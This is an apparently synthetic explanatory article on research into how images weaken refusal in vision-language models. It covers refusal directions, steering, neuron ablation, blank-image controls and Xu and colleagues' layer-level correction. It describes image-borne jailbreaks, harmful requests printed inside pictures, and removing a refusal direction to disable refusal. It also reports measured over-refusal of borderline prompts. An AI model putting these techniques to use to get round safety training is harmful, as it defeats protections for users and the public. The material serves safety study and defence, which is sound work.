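# The layers at which images weaken refusal in vision-language models, and corrections applied there

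## How an image enters a language model, and how refusal is read from its layers

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. Developers usually build one by attaching an image-processing component to an existing language model, which in most cases has gone through safety training and refuses written requests for help with serious crimes. Several research groups report that the combined model refuses less often when an image accompanies the request or carries the harmful part of it. This does not happen in every model. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), five of ten models refused more than 90% of harmful text requests whatever the image.

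An image changes the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. One possible explanation for weakened refusal is that the changed numbers no longer resemble those that lead to a refusal. Checking this requires access to the numbers. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, point out that closed commercial models do not expose them, so the evidence comes from models whose developers publish the weights.

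### The path of one request

LLaVA-1.5, an open model used throughout this research, consists of a 24-layer image encoder called CLIP, a two-layer projector, and Vicuna-7B, a 32-layer language model that serves as the decoder (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026).

A vision-language model's image encoder divides a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. LLaVA-1.5 uses a version of CLIP that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and divides them into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches.

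The language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector of fixed length, so the projector must convert the encoder's vectors to that length. In the original LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the projector was a single matrix $W$. It turned the encoder's output $Z_v$ into $H_v = W Z_v$, a sequence of "visual tokens" in the same space as the word vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network instead. The visual tokens and the question's tokens then form one sequence, and the decoder writes its answer one token at a time, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes.

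The decoder is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the current vector for every token, updates it with information from the tokens before it, and passes the result to the next layer. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. An activation has 4,096 numbers in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Yin and colleagues list 3,584 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 5,120 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, so a vector computed in one of these models has the wrong length for the others.

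Most studies look only at the activation of the prompt's last token at each layer, because it is the only token whose vector can draw on the whole prompt, including the image, and the model predicts the first word of its answer from it. Below, $h^\ell(x)$ is the last-token activation at layer $\ell$ on prompt $x$.

Layer numbers can be ambiguous because the image encoder has layers too. In *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026) intervene at "layers 7–10" of Qwen3-VL-4B. These are encoder layers, which process the image before the decoder receives any input.

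### Where the refusal comes from

LLaVA's developers trained it in two stages. In stage one, they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector on pairs of images and captions. In stage two, they used instructions about images paired with suitable responses, and *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) reports that they updated the projector and the language model together. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* supports this account, since it starts from LLaVA-1.5's stage-one checkpoint and fine-tunes the entire model in stage two. A later overview, *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), says most of the language model stayed frozen throughout, but this is less well supported.

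Stage two of training updates the weights that produce refusals, using data that has little to do with refusing. For LLaVA-1.5, *ViCA* (2026) reports about 665,000 samples from a range of visual-language tasks. The aim is general conversation and reasoning about pictures. The training isn't designed to teach the model which image requests to refuse, so any refusals the finished system shows come mostly from the language model.

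*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a disagreement over whether a language model's ability to refuse survives visual training. Zong and colleagues, who built the VLGuard safety dataset, attribute weaker refusal to forgetting during visual training and to harmful content in the instruction data. Several other studies found that visual training only slightly reduces the safety of the underlying language model. If those studies are right, the model can still refuse, but the image somehow fails to trigger the refusal.

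Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) take this second view in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*. They accept that alignment training contains too few harmful image examples, but argue that this shortage does not fully explain why a model that reliably refuses harmful text fails to refuse a request with the same meaning in another form. The corrections that work on activations all assume that the model has a working refusal mechanism to restore.

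### Subtracting one average from another

Finding that mechanism among 4,096 numbers sounds hopeless, and the usual method is surprisingly crude. Researchers collect two sets of prompts, $A$ and $B$, that differ in the property of interest. They run the model on all of them, average the activations within each set at one layer, and subtract:

$$\mu_A^\ell = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h^\ell(x), \qquad v^\ell = \mu_A^\ell - \mu_B^\ell .$$

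Whatever the two sets have in common, such as the chat format or the language, largely cancels. The remaining vector, the difference in means, points from the typical $B$ prompt to the typical $A$ prompt, and each layer has its own.

In an invented model with two numbers per activation, activations average $(4, 1)$ for harmless requests and $(1, 5)$ for harmful ones. The harmless mean minus the harmful mean is then $(3, -4)$, a vector of length 5.

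Arditi and colleagues applied this method to refusal in 2024. They found a single direction in the activations of text-only chat models. Removing it disabled refusal and adding it induced refusal, according to the summary in *Compositional Unalignment* (2026). That paper also lists later studies that found several safety directions at right angles to one another, and evidence that such vectors transfer unreliably to new inputs. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) challenges the single-direction account in its title. Most work on images still starts from that account.

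Two such vectors matter for what follows, and they answer different questions. The **text safety direction** is the mean activation on harmless text requests minus the mean on harmful ones:

$$s^\ell = \mu^\ell_{\text{harmless}} - \mu^\ell_{\text{harmful}} .$$

Zou and colleagues use this one. The **refusal direction** is the mean on requests the model refuses minus the mean on requests it answers:

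$$r^\ell = \mu^\ell_{\text{refused}} - \mu^\ell_{\text{answered}} .$$

Guo and colleagues compute $r$ from harmful text requests only, comparing those the model refused with those it wrongly answered. So $r$ tracks whether the model refuses, unlike $s$, which tracks the kind of request.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared a refusal direction with a "harmfulness direction", computed as harmful minus harmless. The harmfulness direction is $s$ reversed, apart from the exact token at which the study read the activations. Adding either vector made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, in up to 94% of cases with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. But in a prompting task designed to separate the two, pushing along them produced opposite behaviour.

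Papers name these directions inconsistently, and their signs are even less consistent. Karamat and colleagues subtract safe from unsafe, the reverse of Zou and colleagues' order. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) mixes the two definitions by subtracting harmless requests from harmful ones that the model refuses and calling the result the refusal direction. Yin and colleagues describe a direction from "refused vs. complied" text prompts and credit it to Arditi and colleagues, who contrasted harmful with harmless instructions. Yin and colleagues also do not state which average they subtract from which.

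Subtracting their vector from the model's activations raises refusal of harmful image prompts by 17 percentage points on average. Subtracting a refused-minus-answered vector should make refusals rarer, so theirs is presumably answered-minus-refused. A reader who inferred the sign from the vector's name would probably weaken refusal instead of strengthening it.

### Projection, cosine, probe, steering

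Suppose adding an image to a harmful request moves the request's activation by $m = (5, 0)$ in the two-number model, where $s = (3, -4)$.

**Projection** gives the part of $m$ that lies along $s$:

$$\frac{m \cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\, s = \frac{15}{25}\,(3, -4) = (1.8, -2.4).$$

The rest of the movement, $(3.2, 2.4)$, is at right angles to $s$ and, on this account, does not affect whether the request looks harmful. Zou and colleagues use this form of projection. Guo and colleagues use a shorter version, $h^\top r$, a single number that grows as the activation points more strongly toward refusal. Because they do not divide by the length of $r$, a difference in this number between layers may reflect only a difference in the length of $r$.

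**Cosine similarity** measures how well two vectors agree in direction, whatever their lengths:

$$\cos(m, s) = \frac{m \cdot s}{\|m\|\,\|s\|} = \frac{15}{5 \times 5} = 0.6 .$$

The cosine between two vectors runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (same direction). Random vectors tend to be much closer to right angles in high dimensions than in two. Yin and colleagues give the typical size of the cosine between random vectors of $d$ numbers as $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which is a little over 0.01 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A cosine of 0.3 between two activation vectors is therefore far larger than chance would produce, even though it may look small.

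**A probe** is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the prompt from the activation. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds a constant and checks the sign of the total. With weights $(3, -4)$ and constant 4.5, the average harmless request scores

$$3 \times 4 - 4 \times 1 + 4.5 = 12.5$$

and the average harmful one scores −12.5. Move the harmful activation by the image's $(5, 0)$, to $(6, 5)$, and the score becomes 2.5, on the harmless side, although the request is as harmful as before. In practice a training procedure finds the weights from labelled examples. Zou and colleagues train a separate probe for every layer, with four fifths of their prompts for training and the rest for testing.

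**Steering** changes the activation while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. At a chosen layer one adds a multiple $\alpha$ of a vector, $h' = h + \alpha v$. With $v = s$ and $\alpha = -1$, a typical harmless activation lands exactly on the harmful average:

$$(4, 1) - (3, -4) = (1, 5).$$

A related operation removes a direction altogether by subtracting the activation's own projection onto it.

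There is some evidence that steering vectors taken from text also affect image inputs. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports a test that added a vector for "red" from a text-only model to the image tokens of PaliGemma2-10B, a vision-language model, when the input was a yellow-orange square. The model's answer was orange at moderate strength and red at high strength. The test concerned colour rather than refusal, but it suggests that text and image tokens share some of their geometry.

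Steering at a layer may not change refusal even if a probe can separate safe from unsafe images there. In Qwen3-VL-4B's encoder, Karamat and colleagues found that safe and unsafe images separate clearly at layer 20, but steering layers 18–20 along the separating direction left the refusal rate on unsafe inputs between 80% and 84%, compared with 84% without intervention. The same operation at layers 7–10, applied to all the image's tokens, produced refusal rates ranging from 6% to 96%. When the rate reached 96%, the model also refused 88% of safe inputs, up from 32%.

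Their formula also differs from the plain $h + \alpha v$. They add $\alpha$ times each token's own projection instead of a fixed vector. This multiplies the component already present by $1 + \alpha$. A strength of −4 therefore reverses the component and triples its size, so the sign of $\alpha$ need not mean what it does in the plain formula.

### Counting refusals

The **attack success rate** is the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing, so lower is safer. The **defence success rate** is the share of harmful inputs on which the model gives no harmful answer, so higher is safer. If a model answers 30 of 100 harmful requests, its attack success rate is 30% and, under the same scoring, its defence success rate is 70%.

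Many of these figures come from two sets of test inputs, MM-SafetyBench and FigStep. MM-SafetyBench tests whether a model complies with harmful requests paired with images, across 13 commonly prohibited scenarios such as fraud and malware. FigStep tests whether a model follows harmful instructions written inside an image.

Reported refusal and attack success rates depend heavily on how responses are scored. Zou and colleagues search each response for a fixed list of refusal phrases and count it as harmful if none appears, so a rambling, unhelpful reply still counts as a successful attack. Guo and colleagues use another language model as the judge. Yin and colleagues tried both methods on the same set of image attacks. They measured refusal at 11–32% before any correction with a phrase list that checks only the start of the response, and at 81–95% with a judge model that also counts evasive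 replies as refusals. The per-label agreement between the two scorers was 0.43. Attack success rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same scorer.

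## Checking that the image is what weakens refusal

A refusal rate measured on image inputs does not show that the image weakened refusal, even if the scorer stays the same, because the model might have answered the same request without the image. Before looking at activations, a tester has to change only the image and count refusals again.

### Five conditions and two failures

An experiment can test a request for instructions on forging a passport under five conditions. The first gives the model the text alone. The next three add an image to the same text: a blank white rectangle, an unrelated photograph such as a dog on a beach, or a picture of a forger's workbench. If refusal drops with the rectangle, the mere presence of an image matters. If it drops further with the workbench, what the picture shows also matters. The fifth keeps the workbench but replaces the text with a harmless question,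 such as "How is this done?", so the harm lies only in the image.

The first four conditions test whether an image weakens a refusal that the text already produces. The fifth tests whether harmful content in an image produces a refusal. A model can pass one test and fail the other, and the two failures need different corrections. If the model refuses the text alone, its text-only activation is a sensible target, and a correction can try to move the activation for the image input back towards it. In the fifth condition, the text-only counterpart is a harmless question that the model should answer, so removing the image's whole effect would lead the model to answer, unless someone first described the image in text.

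Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, call the two kinds of input explicitly and implicitly harmful. They argue that a popular explanation of weakened refusal, that images stop the model from recognising harm, rests mainly on implicitly harmful inputs. Test sets of this kind often rewrite an openly harmful request, replacing a sentence that names the crime with "Demonstrate how to perform this activity" and a picture. If the model then answers, the milder wording may be the reason. Some harms, such as fraud or privacy violations, are also hard to recognise in a picture, so the model may never have received the harmful request in a usable form.

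They report that a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate by 28 percentage points on HADES, a set of harmful requests paired with images, when the harmful text was left intact. Attack success also depended on what the image showed. When they covered the pictures with noise at four strengths, it rose as the noise weakened and more of the harmful content became visible. They also ranked five pictures for each request by similarity to its text, and the model answered more often when the picture was a closer match.

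### Ten models, eight image conditions

LLaVA-1.5-7B is an early model, and many newer ones behave differently. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* introduced VISAFE-EVAL, a test set that combines each of 472 harmful requests with eight image conditions and three kinds of text, for about 11,300 inputs per model. The image conditions are no image, a blank image, random noise, an unrelated photograph, a harmful picture, and the harmful request itself shown as plain type, handwriting or a poster. The text is the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction that describes the image as showing an activity and continues "List steps in detail to perform this activity." The researchers had GPT-4o label each response as refusal or compliance.

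The table gives refusal rates in percent for six of the ten models.

| Model | Harmful text, no image | Harmful text, blank image | Harmful text, unrelated photo | Harmful text, harmful picture | Unrelated harmless question, harmful picture | Neutral instruction, harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 76.9 | 18.6 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 99.3 | 95.6 | 41.6 | 56.3 |
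| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 98.1 | 25.4 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 91.5 | 5.5 | 57.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 17.4 | 89.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 77.3 | 67.8 | 3.5 | 10.4 |

Five models refused more than 90% of harmful text requests whatever the image: Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Gemma-4-31B, and Qwen3.5-9B in both its standard and "thinking" versions. They show no weakened refusal to explain, at least on these requests.

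Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate did fall, from 90.7% to 76.9% with a harmful picture. In about half of the cases that flipped from refusal to compliance, the model referred to the image before complying, and the researchers suggest that the picture gave the request a new framing. The blank image lowered this model's refusal rate by 5.5 points and the unrelated photograph did not lower it, so most of the drop depends on what the picture shows. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's rate fell by 11 points with a harmful picture, although the researchers list only Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-2B as exceptions. Qwen3-VL-2B is an exception in the other direction, since its refusal rate rose from 85.6% with no image to between 88% and 99% with any image.

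An unrelated photograph lowered refusal by no more than two points in any of the ten models, but a blank rectangle lowered it by more than seven in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. For at least two of the models, an ordinary photograph changed refusal less than a blank image did, so a blank image is not always the most neutral control.

These rates are high partly because of how the researchers selected the requests. They began with 1,873 and, after a quality screen, kept only those that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. This removed requests that models refuse inconsistently, which are probably the ones where an image is most likely to make a model comply. The researchers therefore limit their conclusions to requests that models mostly refuse as text.

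When a harmful picture came with an unrelated harmless question, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. These low rates don't prove that models ignore harm in images, because answering a question that has nothing to do with the picture is often right. The researchers themselves count refusals here as over-refusal, meaning refusal of a request that deserves an answer. Comparing these rates with refusals of the same question beside a harmless photograph gives a better measure of the harmful picture's effect. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 18.6% of the time with the harmful picture and 18.4% with the harmless one. For five of the ten models, the two rates differed by less than two points, so the harm in the picture was mostly not the cause of those refusals. Qwen3-VL-32B showed the clearest effect, refusing 24.8% of the time with the harmful picture and 8.8% with the harmless one.

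The neutral instruction is a fairer test of harm that only the picture carries, because it asks the model to act on what the picture shows. With pictures of scenes, refusal rates ranged from 10.4% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, whose thinking version had a rate of 50.8%. When the image contained the harmful request as printed words, rates ranged from 61.7% to 100%. InternVL3.5-8B's rate rose from 57.8% with scenes to 89.2% with printed words. The researchers conclude that refusal depends on how much harmful text the model can read in the image. The results are consistent with this, but part of the gap may come from scenes that don't make the harm recognisable, which is the second objection Wei and colleagues raise.

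### Which neurons carry the refusal

A model that refuses some harmful pictures might do so with the same parts it uses for harmful text or with separate ones. The researchers searched for these parts neuron by neuron in all ten models, each of which had about a million neurons. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer's components compute.

First they trained probes to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from harmless requests that it answered, and kept the neurons that best separated the two groups. They labelled the examples by whether the model refused, so that the probes would not simply learn to spot harmful content. But every refused example was harmful and every answered one harmless, so this step alone cannot rule that out. They then tested each candidate's effect on refusal directly. They replaced the neuron's value on a harmful request with its average value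 on harmless requests, and measured how far the probability of opening with a refusal phrase fell. They kept a neuron only if the fall stood out against those of 300 control neurons. Because other neurons can take over when the first ones stop working, they held the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and searched again, for three rounds in all. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B the rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons.

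Searching with text found 48 to 130 neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total or less, concentrated in the middle layers. Silencing them lowered refusal of held-out harmful text by 9 to 33 points. The same search with harmful pictures and the neutral instruction found 0 to 9 neurons per model. Silencing those lowered refusal substantially on pictures from the collection used to find them, but on VISAFE-EVAL it changed refusal by at most 6.3 points and did not always lower it.

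The researchers silenced each set of neurons on the same inputs, harmful pictures with the neutral instruction. Silencing the text neurons cut refusal by 20 points on average. Silencing the visual neurons raised it by 5 points on average, with changes from −6.9 to +24. So neurons found using text alone also account for much of the refusal of harmful pictures, and the researchers' method found no separate visual set that works reliably. This is encouraging for attempts to repair image refusals through the text mechanism.

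The search has limits, though. It found no visual neurons in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, but that model refused only 5.7% of the harmful pictures used in the search, so there was almost no refusal behaviour to locate. In Qwen3.5-9B, silencing the text neurons mainly removed stock refusal phrases. On harmful VISAFE-EVAL text, the drop in refusals measured by the judge model was only 9% as large as the drop measured by a phrase list.

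Testing neurons one at a time would also miss a mechanism spread over many of them. To look for one, the researchers found the directions in activation space that best separate harmful from harmless inputs and removed progressively more of them from the activations. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing five text directions lowered refusal of harmful text by 5 points, and removing fifty lowered it by 6. For harmful pictures, refusal fell by 33 and 53 points. The researchers infer that text safety depends on about five directions and visual safety on at least fifty.

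This inference is weaker than it looks. Removing five text directions left nearly all of the text refusals in place, so the test gives little evidence about where text refusal sits in that model. For pictures, removing fifty random directions lowered refusal by 25 points. After subtracting the random effect, the drop grows only from 22 points with five directions removed to 28 with fifty. The result is still a reason for caution about corrections built on a single text direction, which may restore weakened refusal of harmful text but do little when the harm is in a picture.

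### A blank canvas that moves refusal both ways

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, studied the effect of an image's presence alone. They sent each model the same 100 requests as text and again with a blank white canvas attached. The canvas file was identical for every request in a run, so it carried no information about any particular request. They used harmful requests, ordinary instructions and "borderline" prompts, which sound harmful but are not, such as benign questions about privacy or self-harm.

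Four of the models were commercial hosted models. On borderline prompts, the canvas raised refusal from 12% to 63% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% in GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Refusal changed little in Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 16% to 13%. Refusal of ordinary instructions also barely changed, except in Flash-Lite, where it rose from 1% to 14%. The image thus seems to make these models refuse at a lower level of apparent risk, rather than refuse everything. On harmful requests, attack success fell from 18% to 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 11% to 5% in Flash-Lite and from 6% to 1% in GPT-4o mini, though the last change was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues sometimes say that refusal tightened on four hosted models, but their tables and statement of scope support only three.

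The canvas had different effects across the seven open-weight models. It raised attack success from 48% to 81% on Pixtral-12B and from 37% to 76% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. In LLaVA the outcome changed for 39 requests, always towards a harmful answer. On Qwen3-VL-8B the canvas instead raised refusal of borderline prompts from 51% to 83%. The researchers picked this model for closer study because it showed the largest effect in a scan of five, which is a reason to doubt the result, but two further collections gave rises of 28 and 29 points, compared with the original 32. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B showed no significant change.

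Open weights do not explain the split, since Pixtral-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B both have them and the researchers ran both with the same software. A model's age within its family doesn't explain it neatly either. On borderline prompts, the canvas added 8 points in Qwen2-VL-7B, 1 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 28 in Qwen3-VL-8B, and only the increase in Qwen3-VL-8B was significant. Zhang and colleagues did not read activations, so they cannot identify which component is responsible. Zou and colleagues did read activations and used a blank image for the same purpose, but they concentrated on models in which the image weakens refusal.

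A tester therefore has to repeat the behavioural check on every model. LLaVA-1.5-7B passes it easily. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a blank image does not weaken refusal on ordinary harmful requests, so with those requests there is no weakening to trace to a layer.

### Controls before looking inside the model

The text has to be identical with and without the image, and the comparison has to go request by request, because averages hide changes. With the canvas attached, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal of borderline prompts stayed at 37%, yet 14 of the 100 prompts changed outcome, seven in each direction. Zhang and colleagues use the exact McNemar test, which considers only the prompts that changed. If $b$ prompts moved to refusal and $c$ moved away from it, and the image had no effect, each change would be like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least this uneven is then

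$$p = \min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\, 2^{-(b+c)}\right).$$

Qwen3-VL-8B had 32 changes to refusal and none away from it, which gives $p = 2 \times 2^{-32}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. Both halves of the comparison should also come from the same run, because the model's text-only refusal rate on the same borderline prompts was 51%, 54% and 53% in three runs, even with settings meant to make answers repeatable.

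A test needs more than one blank image, because a tester who tried only one could mistake an effect of colour or size for an effect of images in general. In Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, refusal was 22 points higher with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size. In Qwen3-VL-8B, enlarging the white canvas from 256 to 1,536 pixels a side raised refusal by 16 points. The test should also include an unrelated photograph, which affected refusal quite differently from the blank image in the ten-model study.

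Attaching an image also makes the input longer, and length alone could affect refusal. Zhang and colleagues checked this on Qwen3-VL-8B by padding the request with harmless filler sentences until it had as many extra tokens as the largest canvas, about 2,300. Refusal stayed at the text-only rate of 54% with the filler but reached 86% with the canvas. Mentioning an image can also have an effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hardly reacted to the canvas, refused 14% of borderline prompts with no added instructions and 40% when a message told it to disregard any attached file, although no file was attached. A test that adds a phrase such as "look at the image" only in the image condition therefore can't separate the effect of the phrase from the effect of the image.

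The test also needs a baseline rate of harmful answers that can rise or fall. Without an image, Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to only 2% of plainly harmful requests, so the canvas could hardly lower the rate, and the tightening showed up only on the borderline prompts. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a different set of harmful requests, in plain wording and in three published disguises. The canvas lowered attack success from 17% to 7% for the plain wording, and also lowered it for two of the disguises, though one of those drops was not significant. For the third disguise, attack success rose from 63% to 73%, just short of significance. The direction of the effect may depend on how the request is written, even within one model.

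For the fifth condition, in which only the picture is harmful, the tester has to check that the question is harmless when read without the picture. *VLSBench* (2024) documents how often questions fail this check because they already reveal the image's harmful content, a problem it calls visual safety information leakage. One of its examples, from a benchmark that puts harmful instructions inside images, repeats those instructions in the accompanying text. A model can refuse such an input without using the image. To prevent this, the tester can run a safety classifier on each question alone and discard any that it flags.

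Refusal is also a crude measure for this condition. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) pairs harmful images with harmless requests such as "Describe this image" and sorts the responses into refusals, direct answers and safe completions, which help with the harmless request while handling the danger responsibly. In one example, where the image contains a question about self-harm, most models gave a safe completion, GPT-4.1 refused, and the Qwen models answered too freely. A scorer with only two categories, refusal and compliance, would count the safe completions as the same as either the Qwen answers or the refusal.

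Finally, the scorer must treat both conditions alike. A judge's errors mostly cancel when the tester subtracts one refusal rate from the other, unless the judge is stricter when an image is present. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge model with human labels on 100 responses, about half of them to image inputs. The judge overcounted refusals by 4.1 points for text and 7.8 points for images. The margin of error on the 3.8-point gap runs from −8.3 to +15.9, so the gap may be due to chance. If it is real, a judge with that bias would exaggerate increases in refusal and hide part of any decrease. A shift of a few points, such as the 5.5-point drop in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate with a blank image, would then be too small to interpret without human labels.

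## Finding the layers where refusal forms

In a 2024 paper published at ICLR in 2025, Xu and colleagues tried to locate the decoder layers where a model's refusal of text inputs forms. They concluded that refusal forms at specific layers, and that images fail to trigger it because their activations at those layers do not match those of text with the same meaning.

### The same content as a caption and as a picture

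Xu and colleagues paired 20,531 harmful images, in seven categories, with captions that had the same meaning. They gave the captions and the images separately to three open vision-language models. They also gave the captions to the language model inside each: Mistral-7B in LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B in InstructBlip and Qwen-7B-Chat in Qwen-VL-Chat. LLaMA-2-7B judged whether each response was toxic.

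The table gives the defence success rates of the vision-language models in percent.

| Category | LLaVA-1.6, captions | LLaVA-1.6, images | InstructBlip, captions | InstructBlip, images | Qwen-VL-Chat, captions | Qwen-VL-Chat, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 26.78 | 1.05 | 15.46 | 1.28 | 70.64 | 4.23 |
| Gore | 11.72 | 0.56 | 7.11 | 0.12 | 33.86 | 1.46 |
| Insulting gestures | 42.97 | 0.78 | 30.22 | 0.57 | 76.26 | 5.15 |
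| Alcohol | 32.03 | 0.25 | 21.05 | 0.00 | 83.25 | 5.48 |
| Cigarettes | 22.84 | 0.17 | 15.76 | 0.00 | 82.80 | 4.41 |
| Guns | 51.94 | 1.95 | 39.27 | 0.75 | 86.90 | 5.72 |
| Knives | 43.06 | 1.22 | 30.60 | 0.23 | 88.73 | 5.40 |

Each vision-language model scored within three points of its underlying language model on captions in every category. Visual training had therefore barely reduced the models' ability to refuse harmful text, which supports the second side of the dispute that Zou and colleagues describe. No model defended against more than 6% of the images in any category. Qwen-VL-Chat defended against 86.90% of the gun captions but only 5.72% of the gun images.

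These rates measure danger less well than they seem to. In their later safety tests, Xu and colleagues show the model an image and instruct it to describe the harmful content. Describing a photograph of a cigarette or a kitchen knife is often a good answer, and some of the refusals of captions are probably over-refusals. The content and the judge were the same for both columns, so the gap between them still needs explaining.

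In these image tests, only the picture is harmful, so Wei and colleagues' objection applies. The diagnosis does not cover cases where a model refuses a harmful request written entirely in text but answers it when a blank image is added.

### Reading a layer through the output vocabulary

A decoder normally produces words only after its last layer. It multiplies the final activation of the last token by a matrix $W$, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Each layer only adds to a running vector, so a researcher can apply the same matrix to the activation at an earlier layer and see which words the model would favour if it stopped there. For layer $j$, Xu and colleagues write

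$$P_j(x) = \text{softmax}(W H_j),$$

where $H_j$ is the last-token activation at that layer and $x$ is a candidate next word. They then measure how much each word gained from the layer before:

$$D_j(x) = \log \frac{P_j(x)}{P_{j-1}(x)} .$$

Their algorithm starts at the second layer and moves upward. At each layer it finds the vocabulary word with the largest $D_j$. If that word belongs to a fixed set of apology words, such as "sorry" and "apologize", the algorithm stops and returns the layer's number. If no layer meets this condition, it returns −1.

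The following invented example has four layers and a vocabulary of four words.

| | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "The" | "Here" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Layer 2 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Layer 3 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Layer 4 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At layer 2, "Sure" grows most, with $D_2 = \log(0.39/0.19) \approx 0.72$, while the probability of "Sorry" has not changed. At layer 3, "Sorry" has $D_3 = \log(0.08/0.01) \approx 2.08$ and "Sure" only 0.03, so the algorithm returns layer 3. This layer marks only the start of the turn toward refusal, because "Sure" is still five times as likely as "Sorry" there and "Sorry" does not take the lead until layer 4.

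Because $D_j$ depends on a ratio, words with tiny probabilities can dominate it. A word that goes from one in a million to four in a million scores about 1.39, twice as much as a word that goes from 20% to 40%. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of words, most of them very unlikely. At some layers, a rare and irrelevant word probably scores higher than "sorry" even when "sorry" has become meaningfully more likely, so the algorithm picks too late a layer. A meaningless jump in a rare apology word would make it pick too early a layer.

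Xu and colleagues ran the algorithm on many captions and took the lowest and highest layers it returned as the ends of each model's safety range. A single unusual caption can therefore widen the range at either end.

### Masking the harmful words

To test the range, Xu and colleagues looked at attention, the step in which each layer decides how much information a token takes from every earlier token. They had GPT-4o pick out the harmful words in each caption. At every layer they then computed the share of the last token's attention that went to those words:

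$$R = \sum_{i \in C} A_j^i ,$$

where $C$ is the set of harmful tokens and $A_j^i$ is the attention that the last token pays to token $i$ at layer $j$. In all three models, the layers that the algorithm had marked coincided with the peaks in $R$.

They then divided the 32 layers of each of the three decoders into blocks of five (0–4, 5–9 and so on, with only layers 30 and 31 in the last). In one block at a time, they masked the harmful words so that no information could flow from them, and counted how many captions the model still defended against. Defence fell most when the masked block lay in the marked range.

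The masking result is better evidence than the attention peaks because it comes from changing the model and measuring the effect. It shows that refusal depends on reading the harmful words at those depths. But describing the caption's content correctly would also depend on reading those words, quite possibly at the same depths. Masking the key words of harmless questions and counting wrong answers would show whether the marked layers matter specifically for refusal. The result also locates the layers only roughly, since each block covers about a sixth of the decoder.

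### Text and image at the marked layers

Next, Xu and colleagues compared captions with their images at every decoder layer. They averaged the activations over each caption's tokens and over its image's tokens, then took the cosine similarity of the two averages. As a reference they used a version of CLIP, a network trained to give matching pictures and texts similar vectors. At the marked layers, the cosine similarity was significantly lower in the vision-language models than in CLIP for the same pairs.

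They infer that the layers responsible for refusal cannot represent the meaning of an image as they do that of text. But cosines from different networks' spaces aren't directly comparable, so CLIP's value is a weak reference. A better one would be the cosine between images and *unrelated* captions in the same model at the same layer. If matching pairs scored no higher than mismatched ones, the averages would lack the image's meaning. These averages are also taken over all tokens, whereas most other studies use last-token activations.

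The strongest part of the diagnosis is an attempt to undo the mismatch. While the model processed a harmful image, Xu and colleagues took the average activation of the matching caption at layer $j$ and added it to the activation of every image token:

$$I_j^k \leftarrow I_j^k + \text{mean}(T_j),$$

where $I_j^k$ is the activation of the $k$-th image token and $T_j$ holds the activations of the caption's tokens. The result became the input to layer $j+1$. They did this one block at a time, as in the masking test. Defence against harmful images rose significantly, and rose most when the block lay in the marked range.

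The recovery was partial. According to the paper's chart, Qwen-VL-Chat defended against fewer than 25% of the images even with the best block, compared with an average of about 75% of captions. InstructBlip defended against fewer than 12% of the images, compared with about 23% of captions.

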